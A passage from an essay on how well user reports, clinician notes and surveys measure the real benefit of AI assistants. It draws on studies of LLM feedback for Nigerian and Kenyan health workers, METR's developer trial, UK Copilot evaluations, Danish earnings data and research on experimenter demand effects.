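Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested feedback from a language model in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The users were 21 community health workers with a three-year diploma. In understaffed public clinics, such workers often treat patients without a doctor. Each visit went as follows:

1. A health worker examined the patient and drafted a care plan, with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
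2. The clinic's software sent the draft to the language model, which returned a short critique.
3. The health worker revised the plan or left it as it was.
4. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The health worker's plans had no effect on it.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them.
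6. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without knowing which was the revised one.

The first draft is an unusually good guide to what the worker would have proposed without feedback, because the same worker wrote it for the same patient a few minutes earlier. If anything, the design favours the revised plan, because a second look alone can improve a plan.

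The study included 660 patients. Until late February 2025, a software fault always showed physicians the first draft first. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used only the 491 later patients for the blind ratings, and had complete ratings for 450 of them.

After the feedback, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. They said in 95% of visits that the feedback had helped them provide better care. The other checks gave different results. In the table, a fault is a plan that the reviewer did not consider completely appropriate, except in the last row, where it is a treatment that did not fit the patient's test result.

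| Who or what checked the plans | Cases | Faulty before feedback | Faulty after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from notes | 59 selected patients | 63% | 48% |
| On-site physicians | The same 59 | 93% | 90% |
| On-site physicians | 450 patients | 64% | 63% |
| Laboratory tests | 1,416 pairs of patient and illness | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Only the change in the first row is larger than chance would easily produce. The estimate in the third row is fairly precise. Its standard error of 1.6 points implies a range from about 4 points better to 2 points worse, so a large improvement is unlikely, even though nearly two thirds of the first drafts had something to correct. The on-site physicians found some small improvements. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points, from 38%, but the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

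The changes in laboratory testing were also mixed. Health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but they added tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection, nearly all for patients who turned out not to have the condition. Of the 49 patients with anaemia, four would have been tested under the first drafts and five under the revised plans.

The on-site physicians are not a perfect standard. They too ordered the test for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia. They ordered a malaria test for nine of the 15 patients who had malaria, while the health workers' first drafts included one for 13. A revised plan could therefore have been better than the physician thought. But the laboratory tests, which don't depend on the physicians' judgement, also showed no clear gain in treatment.

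Abaluck and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5, to classify the suggestions in the feedback. There were 3.8 suggested changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, compared with the 53% expected if they had picked at random. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing helpful suggestions, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the feedback improves care.

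What health workers reported also depended on how they were asked. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because the form required them to explain any error they reported. In a survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the model's feedback had contained errors.

### Why the two groups of physicians disagreed

The three academic physicians worked at a university and a teaching hospital in Kano. They had not met the patients, but they read the on-site physician's notes, the test results and both of the health worker's plans, without knowing which plan was which. Abaluck and colleagues gave them cases in which the on-site physician had rated the first draft as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academic ratings are therefore weak evidence about the typical patient. With 59 patients, chance may also explain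 part of the disagreement.

Much of the rest seems to concern high blood pressure. The researchers had told the model to give it low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. Yet in the sample reply they print, about a patient with a joint problem in one leg and a blood pressure of 163/107, the first recommendation is to recheck and manage the blood pressure. The academic physicians expected much more benefit to patients from such additions than the on-site physicians did.

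Either group could be right. The academic physicians had more training, and untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke many years later. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in about a painful leg would keep taking tablets for something else. Nobody followed these patients, and because the on-site physicians treated all of them, the study could not have shown an effect on their health even with follow-up.

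### How better notes can look like better care

A reviewer who judges care from notes can check whether the treatment fits the recorded history, but not whether the clinician asked a question and forgot to record the answer. For example, an injection looks unnecessary if the note omits that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. If an assistant prompts the clinician to record the vomiting, the note looks better even though the patient gets the same injection.

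Clinicians leave much of what they do out of the record. *Sensitivity* is the share of the things a clinician did that appear in the record. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a review of studies that compared records with what happened in the consultation, reports a sensitivity of 83% for measuring blood pressure in one study but only 31% for advice to stop smoking. Suppose clinicians give this advice to half of their patients who smoke. With a sensitivity of 31%, the advice appears in about 16% of those patients' notes. If an assistant doubles the sensitivity to 62%, it appears in 31% of them. A reviewer would conclude that clinicians were giving the advice twice as often, although patients were receiving it no more often than before.

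Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. For *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), 108 physicians rated notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Of the clinicians with access, 36 (63%) answered a survey, and all of them said the tool had improved the quality of their care.

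OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reported that AI Consult had "substantially reduced diagnostic and treatment errors". The raters counted errors that were visible in the clinicians' notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where a reviewer depends most on how much the clinician wrote. Longer notes probably don't explain the whole reduction, since the raters also saw fewer wrong medicines, but the study cannot separate the effect of longer notes from that of better care.

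Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the notes. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors, while the physicians had found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians had already revised their notes in response to one language model and may have learned to write in a way that another would rate highly, which could explain the difference.

Asking patients only partly solves the problem. When Penda's staff phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients responded. Patients also cannot easily judge whether they received the right treatment. Among those whose medicines a physician rater considered inappropriate, 7.9% sought further care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only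 appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients do not seek care elsewhere when they feel they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test, which began in April 2025 and had patients' health as its main outcome. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main analysis covered 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled.

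The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the patients nor the callers knew whether the clinician had used AI Consult, so gratitude for the tool could not bias the answers.

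The panel also rated notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. These ratings are open to the same doubt as those in the earlier study, and perhaps more, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. Among the 826 patients who answered a satisfaction survey, the median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups.

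Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which slightly favors the control group. The trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favors AI Consult. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1 (no difference), and neither odds ratio is good evidence of a difference.

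The reversal probably comes from differences between clinics. The split between the two groups varied across the 16 sites. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there can have more failures even if the tool helps. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

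| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because three quarters of its patients came from the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic and then combines the comparisons. Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for differences between clinicians, so that a few clinicians with many failures would not dominate the result. They do not report failures by clinic, so this explanation remains an inference.

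The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it should not be reported as though fewer treatments had failed. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Readers would probably not realise from this that the group with the tool had eight more failures than the other group. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this adds little evidence because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 results are not independent.

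### Whether better decisions are enough

The trial recorded only 196 failures, so it could detect a large effect but not a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a central estimate of five fewer. If that estimate is right, the tool could be well worth having. The language model cost 4 cents a patient, or $40 per 1,000, so each failure prevented would cost $8, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to settle the question.

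In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, another co-author, Alastair Denniston, argues that we should expect a null result even from a useful tool. Many illnesses seen in primary care pass by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change what happens to patients. Two weeks is also too short for many benefits to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow signal from the tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. This is good evidence that the tool helped one child, and a count of treatment failures after 14 days might well miss that benefit. But one case doesn't show how often this happens, or how often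 a signal leads to needless tests.

Denniston's argument is sound if the decisions were better, but most of the evidence that they were comes from notes. Agweyu and colleagues also examined specific decisions and found little change. Clinicians with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group. Among patients with a high fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment in the AI Consult group, compared with 46% in the control group. Both differences could be due to chance, and the second is based on only 315 patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

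Clinicians may often have disregarded good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them and ignored nearly a quarter. Sound advice can therefore have little effect on patients, just as correct advice about lime did little for average harvests in Kenya when few farmers acted on it.

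Older computer systems that advise clinicians have a similar record. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a review of 55 randomised trials published up to January 2010, found improved care in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it and improved patient outcomes in 11 of the 36 that measured them. The lower success rate for patient outcomes is a reason not to treat better care as a reliable *surrogate outcome*, an early result that stands in for a later one. Better care may still have helped patients in trials that found no improvement, since effects on health are harder to detect.

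Some medical AI has produced measurable benefits for patients. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* describes a trial at two Taiwanese hospitals in which physicians received AI alerts about their patients' electrocardiograms. Among nearly 16,000 patients, deaths within 90 days were 17% lower in the group with alerts. The alerts were specific warnings about hospital patients, among whom deaths are far more common than at a neighbourhood clinic, so the trial is weak evidence about whether general advice on coughs and fevers helps patients.

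Where patient outcomes are too rare or too slow to measure, evaluators can at least test clinicians' decisions without relying on notes. They can, for example, send *standardised patients*, who are trained to present the same symptoms to every clinician and record what the clinician does. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, used such visitors in New Jersey because differences in physicians' performance "are not always discernible from the medical record". If clinicians with an assistant treated these visitors better than clinicians without one, Denniston's argument would have much firmer support.

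## Why users misjudge how they would have done without the tool

The health workers in Kano were judging advice about other people's illnesses. People who use an assistant for their own work should be better judges of whether it helped, but they still have to guess how they would have done without it. A programmer knows when she started and finished a task and how tired she felt afterwards, but not how long it would have taken without the tool. She can't find out by repeating the task by hand, because the second attempt would be easier than the first. People can guess badly even after many hours with a tool.

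### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The clearest measurement of this error comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The researchers studied 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to) and had worked on those projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

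The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but at the end of the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, on projects that the developers knew extremely well. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, although its follow-up trial lost too many keen AI users to measure how much more. The size of the original slowdown was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even if the true figure was 2%, the developers' belief was off by 22 percentage points.

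Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. If the developer remembers the 119 minutes correctly and believes that AI cut the time by 20%, she must think that she would otherwise have needed 119 ÷ 0.8, or about 149 minutes. In minutes saved, her report breaks down as follows:

reported benefit (30) = true gain (−19) + counterfactual error (49)

Some of the 49 minutes may instead reflect demand or novelty, since the developers knew that METR was studying AI. But they are unlikely to have simply lost track of time. The trial used the developers' own records of how long each task took, which Becker and colleagues checked against screen recordings. On the tasks with screen recordings, the developers' times showed a slowdown of 24% and the recordings showed 25%. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take also had a correlation of about 0.6 with the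 actual times. They could tell long tasks from short ones and say afterwards how long each had taken, but they misjudged how their work with AI compared with work without it.

One reason may be that the developers' own experience taught them little about AI's effect. Each completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. A 19% difference would be very hard to notice among so few tasks of such varied length. Their estimates of the time saved barely changed, from 24% before the study to 20% after it. Economists and machine-learning experts who predicted the result were even more optimistic, at 39% and 38%, so the developers may have been repeating a common belief about AI as much as describing their own experience.

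### Effort, waiting and output

People may also mistake less effort for less time. One of the developers said that working with AI "felt like less effort", another admitted to not really thinking about some of the problems, and a third noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that the developers were getting something of value from it. That may well be right, since someone might reasonably accept slower work if it is easier. But users' answers can mislead an evaluator who asks about time if they are based on effort.

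Users can easily forget the time they spend waiting for an AI tool and checking its work. In screen recordings of 44 tasks where AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it, which comes to about 16 minutes on a two-hour task. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Work on a rejected suggestion doesn't appear in the finished code, though one developer recalled wasting at least an hour on an attempt that he threw away. The trial doesn't show how much of this time the developers left out when they estimated their savings. Newer AI agents, which can work alone for much longer, may have made the estimate harder. Some developers told METR that they worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and then found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken.

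People do see their output. With AI, developers in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the task to take. The difference could be due to chance, and longer code may not do more than shorter code. Even when people do get more done, they may create extra work for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from the engineering systems of 4,000 teams. Individual developers were producing more, but the time spent reviewing their code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. A developer who counts only her own finished work would miss most of this.

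Users can also underestimate how much time a tool saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Programmers who had the assistant finished a small, self-contained task 55.8% faster than those without it, but on average they estimated the gain at about 35%, which was about 21 percentage points too low. The developers in METR's trial overestimated their gain by 39 points. Evaluators therefore can't correct reports of time saved by reducing them all by a standard amount.

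User reports also don't reliably identify who has benefited. Lobentanzer also describes a study by Adler-Milstein and colleagues of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. Of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on their notes. Documentation time did fall slightly, by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each increase of 10 percentage points in use of the scribe. But the study found no overall association between thinking one had saved time and actually having saved it. A hospital that renewed licences for the doctors who reported the largest savings might have done as well by choosing doctors at random.

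### Three times the speed, twice the value

A tool can also change which tasks people do, so that "How much faster are you?" has more than one answer. For example, a researcher might spend her whole 40-hour week on analysis. She then gets an assistant that doesn't speed up her analysis but builds dashboards ten times as fast as she could by hand. She now spends 36 hours on analysis and 4 on dashboards that would have taken her 40. Her week's work would have taken 76 hours by hand, so she can truthfully say that she works 1.9 times as fast. But she would never have built the dashboards by hand, because they weren't worth 40 hours to her. If they are worth as much to her as 6 hours of analysis, the value of her week has risen by 5%, from 40 hours of analysis to the equivalent of 42.

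METR tried to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on the value of work in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast. Three differently worded questions about how much AI increased the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents estimated that this increase was 1.3 times in March 2025 and forecast that it would be 2.5 times in March 2027.

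Even the lower figures may be too high. METR designed two of the value questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look up the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat cotton farmers' bids, because nobody had to pay. Still, METR doesn't consider the averages implausible, and most of the experiments that found smaller gains used older tools.

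METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their first impressions, in which case other respondents would also have given lower answers if they had known about the trial. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, but its staff may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer opportunities to use AI.

Such surveys can inform serious decisions. In a February 2026 report on the risks from its AI, Anthropic, which makes Claude, cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

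### Twenty-six minutes a day

Governments have also relied on reported time savings. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from 7,115 users who picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. The experiment had no comparison group. The Government Digital Service notes that the savings are self-reported and advises readers to consider them alongside research on how reliable such figures are. In a press release, the UK government presented the 26 minutes as time saved, without that caution, and promised "a significant productivity boost"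 across the public workforce.

One of the participating departments, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), for which 300 staff kept a diary for a week. Of these staff, 72% were satisfied and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would normally have done the task at all.

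The evaluators used these last two answers to adjust the savings. Suppose a user spent half an hour making a picture with Copilot and thought it would have taken two hours by hand. This counted as an hour and a half saved, unless the user threw the picture away or made it only because they had Copilot. In those cases, the evaluators counted the half hour as lost. The table gives the average saving per task in hours.

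| Task | As reported | Adjusted for unused results | Also adjusted for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

After the adjustment, the savings on drafting hardly change, because people mostly drafted documents they needed anyway, but the savings on images become a loss. The adjustment is arguably too harsh, since it treats every extra task as worthless, and some of the extra brainstorming may have produced good ideas. However, it does not correct errors in people's guesses about what a task would have taken without Copilot, and every figure in the table still depends on those guesses.

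To check those guesses, the department watched a few people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries scored higher for accuracy and quality, which fits the diaries. But they took longer to analyse data in Excel, 25 minutes compared with about 20.5, and their work was less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, but it had collected little data that could have shown this.

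The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusting for differences in grade, job and keenness on AI. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. This comparison is a better basis for an estimate than users' answers alone, but staff got licences by volunteering or through a colleague's nomination, and nobody had surveyed them before the trial. If the people who got licences were already quicker at their work, some of the 19-minute difference would have existed without Copilot. Both groups also reported their own outcomes.

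### Where the saved time goes

None of the British evaluations checked whether the saved time affected anything that employers or tax offices record. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did so for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter most, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. Statistics Denmark then linked each person's answers to official monthly records of earnings and working hours.

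Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but they were already earning more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the earnings of users and non-users changed after that date. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no detectable change in earnings among people who used chatbots daily, or among those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

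An hour is an eighth of an eight-hour day, so if people spent that hour on extra work and were paid in proportion, their earnings would rise by more than 12%. The result is less surprising for the typical user. An earlier version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3%, or about 14 minutes a day. If half of that had reached people's pay, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, and the study could have missed an increase that small.

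Humlum and Vestergaard consider it possible that users imagined their time savings, and cite METR's trial, but they doubt that this explains everything. They also asked people directly whether chatbots had affected their earnings, and 97.7% of users said no, which agrees with the official records. A worker who says that a chatbot saves her an hour a day but has not changed her pay may be right about both.

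Workers can save time without earning more, for several reasons. The most obvious is that they fill the time with other things. In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they spent at least some of the saved time on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. If people were already doing their most important tasks, the ones they add are worth less, so an hour saved adds less value than an average hour of work.

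Chatbots also create work, sometimes for people who don't use them. Checking AI output and keeping its use within ethical and legal rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. If a student saves an evening by using a chatbot for an essay, and a teacher spends an extra half hour as a result, a survey of chatbot users would count only the student's time.

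Some time savings only move the delay or the work elsewhere. If an official drafts a briefing in two hours instead of four and then waits three days for approval, the briefing arrives barely any sooner. Lobentanzer reviews a study in which doctors using an AI scribe spent 46 seconds less per patient on documentation but more time on electronic records after hours.

Finally, extra output may not raise the worker's pay. Most of the Danish workers negotiate pay once a year, and an employer may not know who has become faster, or may keep the gain. Workers may also accept the same pay for easier work. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether employers profited. Their earnings data stop in December 2024, before the much more capable models of the past two years.

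The records did show that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation by the end of 2024, and that earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who had changed than for other employed Danes. People often change occupation for better pay, with or without a chatbot, so the tool may account for only part of this difference.

Earnings are a fairer test of an assistant for people who work for themselves than for employees. A farmer who harvests more because of good advice can sell the extra crop and keep what is left after costs, while an office worker who finishes early usually gets another task rather than more pay.

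## Experimenter demand, courtesy and expectations

A user who knew exactly how much an assistant had helped her might still misreport it when asked. She may want to please the researcher, or to be polite about something she was given. She may also work differently because she is in a study, or because she believes she has help. These four effects call for different remedies, though people often group them together.

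A demand effect starts when a participant guesses what the researcher wants to find. Suppose a civil servant trialling an AI office assistant suspects that her department hopes to announce large time savings. She thinks the assistant saves her about ten minutes a day, but she ticks the box for a larger saving.

*Courtesy* towards the provider can bias answers even when respondents haven't guessed what the research is testing. Someone who has used a service for free may praise it because complaining would feel ungrateful. Anthropic (2025) used its own AI tool to interview 1,250 professionals about their work with AI, so anyone with complaints about AI had to make them to one of the company's products. Some people may have softened their complaints for that reason, though others may find it easier to be blunt with a machine.

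People may also behave differently because someone is watching, which researchers call a *Hawthorne effect*. The programmers in METR's trial recorded their screens while they worked, and may have taken fewer breaks than usual. If they cut their breaks equally with and without AI, the comparison would still be about right.

In a *placebo effect*, the expectation of help changes the outcome itself. A student who believes an AI tutor has matched the exercises to her level may concentrate harder and score better, even if the software picks the exercises at random.

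Courtesy distorts only what people say, so an evaluator can avoid it by measuring the outcome directly, for example by weighing the harvest or checking purchase records. This usually works for demand effects too, although some participants also work harder to produce the result they think the researcher wants. Observation and placebo effects change what people do, so they also affect measured outcomes.

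### Telling participants what the researcher hopes for

Researchers can't directly observe how a participant would have behaved without any idea of what they wanted. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) got around this by deliberately influencing participants in both directions. One of their tasks was the dictator game, in which a participant receives a dollar and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. They told some participants that they expected people reading these instructions to be more generous than usual, and others that they expected them to be less generous. Both statements were honest, because the researchers did expect the instructions to shift each group's behavior in the stated direction.

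If *a* is the average gift without any demand, and *a⁺* and *a⁻* are the averages after a push up and a push down, then

*a⁻* ≤ *a* ≤ *a⁺*

This holds under two assumptions. The first is that people tend to go along with the researcher's wishes rather than defy them. When de Quidt and colleagues had the same people play twice, with and without a push, only about 5% moved in the opposite direction. The second is that the hints in an ordinary study are weaker than an explicit statement. The method cannot test this, so evaluators have to judge it for the study in question.

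Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 online participants, the two averages differed by a mean of 0.13 standard deviations. The gap ranged from almost zero, in a task that measured unpaid effort, to 0.29 in a game about repaying trust. Stronger wording, beginning "You will do us a favor if you", widened the mean gap to 0.6 standard deviations, and to 1.06 in the most sensitive task.

An evaluator of an AI assistant could use the same method. Suppose a department asks a random group of its staff how many minutes a day an assistant saves them, and the average answer is 26. It tells a second random group that it expects high answers and a third that it expects low ones, and they average 29 and 23. Demand could then account for at most 3 of the 26 minutes. The other 23 could still be wrong, because staff who honestly misjudge how long the work would have taken without the assistant will do so in all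 three groups.

An error of 0.13 standard deviations matters more when the effect being measured is small. It could not explain the rise of nearly three standard deviations in Gujarati farmers' trust in phone advice, but it is about as large as the hotline's whole effect on their use of recommended inputs (0.125 standard deviations).

### How far good design removes the problem

In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, that bounding their size works well where doubts remain, and that their potential impact is limited. Good design mostly means hiding the hypothesis. Economists describe a task in neutral terms, show each participant only one version of it, keep answers anonymous, and pay people according to their choices, so that pleasing the researcher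 costs them money.

The evidence for this is fairly strong. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could use demand to overturn well-known results. In one task, students named the most they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10. People usually overpay for such unlikely wins, and the students offered $1.87 on average for a ticket worth $1. When the researchers asked students, as a favour, to offer less than they normally would, the average was still $1.74. The researchers also asked students to offer more for a nine-in-ten chance, which people usually undervalue, and the students still undervalued it.

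Other studies suggest the effects are small but uneven. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers openly signalled what they expected. On average, the signals moved responses by 0.21 standard deviations in the expected direction, but the effect varied widely between studies. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found only modest demand effects.

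Winichakul and colleagues did create a false difference between two conditions in one case, when the true difference was zero and the online sample was large. They did this by asking one group to go higher and the other to go lower. This manipulation is extreme, but an evaluator of a popular assistant may well have a large online sample and a true effect close to zero.

### Asking people to judge a gift

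Surveys of users lack most of the protections the review describes. A farmer asked "Did FarmerChat improve your season?" can easily tell the purpose of the question and loses nothing by answering generously. A World Bank blog post notes that the online participants in the bounding experiments never met the researchers, had no future dealings with them, and faced trivial stakes. It contrasts them with people in a development programme, who may have received life-changing sums of money, may know the staff, and may think their answers will affect whether they get anything next year.

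Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, tested something closer to a user survey. In Bangalore, they stopped rickshaw drivers and approached students at an elite science institute, and showed each person two identical 21-second music videos on identical phones. The interviewer said one phone used her new video player, asked for an honest opinion, and then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same.

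Of the 200 people who saw identical videos, 103 preferred the interviewer's, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The ratio of the first group to the second was about 2.5 to 1 overall. It was highest (35 to 7) when a white foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, and lowest (24 to 14) when a local interviewer spoke to students.

Dell and colleagues then made the interviewer's video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. The table shows how many of the 50 people in each condition preferred the worse video.

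| Participants | Interviewer linked to neither video | Local interviewer linked to the worse video | Foreign interviewer linked to the worse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | 8% | 36% | 54% |
| Students | 2% | Not tested | 20% |

When the foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers, the rise from 8% to 54% was roughly one standard deviation of the answers. That is far above the average of 0.13 standard deviations for a mild hint in the online tasks, and close to the largest response to a direct request for a favour. Results from experimental tasks therefore do not apply to every situation in which someone asks people what they think of her product.

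These figures may not apply directly to AI assistants. A driver had only a few seconds of video to judge by and no reason to care about the answer, while a farmer who has used an app for months has much more experience to draw on. All the participants were men, and there was only one local and one foreign interviewer, both women, so part of the difference may come from the two individuals. Some drivers may also have sincerely seen a better picture because they expected one from a new player. That would be an effect of expectation rather than politeness, though either would inflate a satisfaction score.

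In most surveys of AI users, the pressure to please is probably somewhere between that of an anonymous online task and that of a developer interviewing a rickshaw driver in person. The interviewers who phoned FarmerChat's users worked for 60 Decibels and had not built the app, which should have reduced the pressure to give favorable answers. But a farmer may not distinguish between a charity and the firm it hires. Independent interviewers also don't guarantee accurate answers, since purchase records in Kenya contradicted some farmers' claims to have bought lime.

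The pressure can also work against the programme. The World Bank post mentions a trial of cash payments to families in which the control group overstated school attendance more than the families who got the money did.

### Following advice from a chat about hobbies

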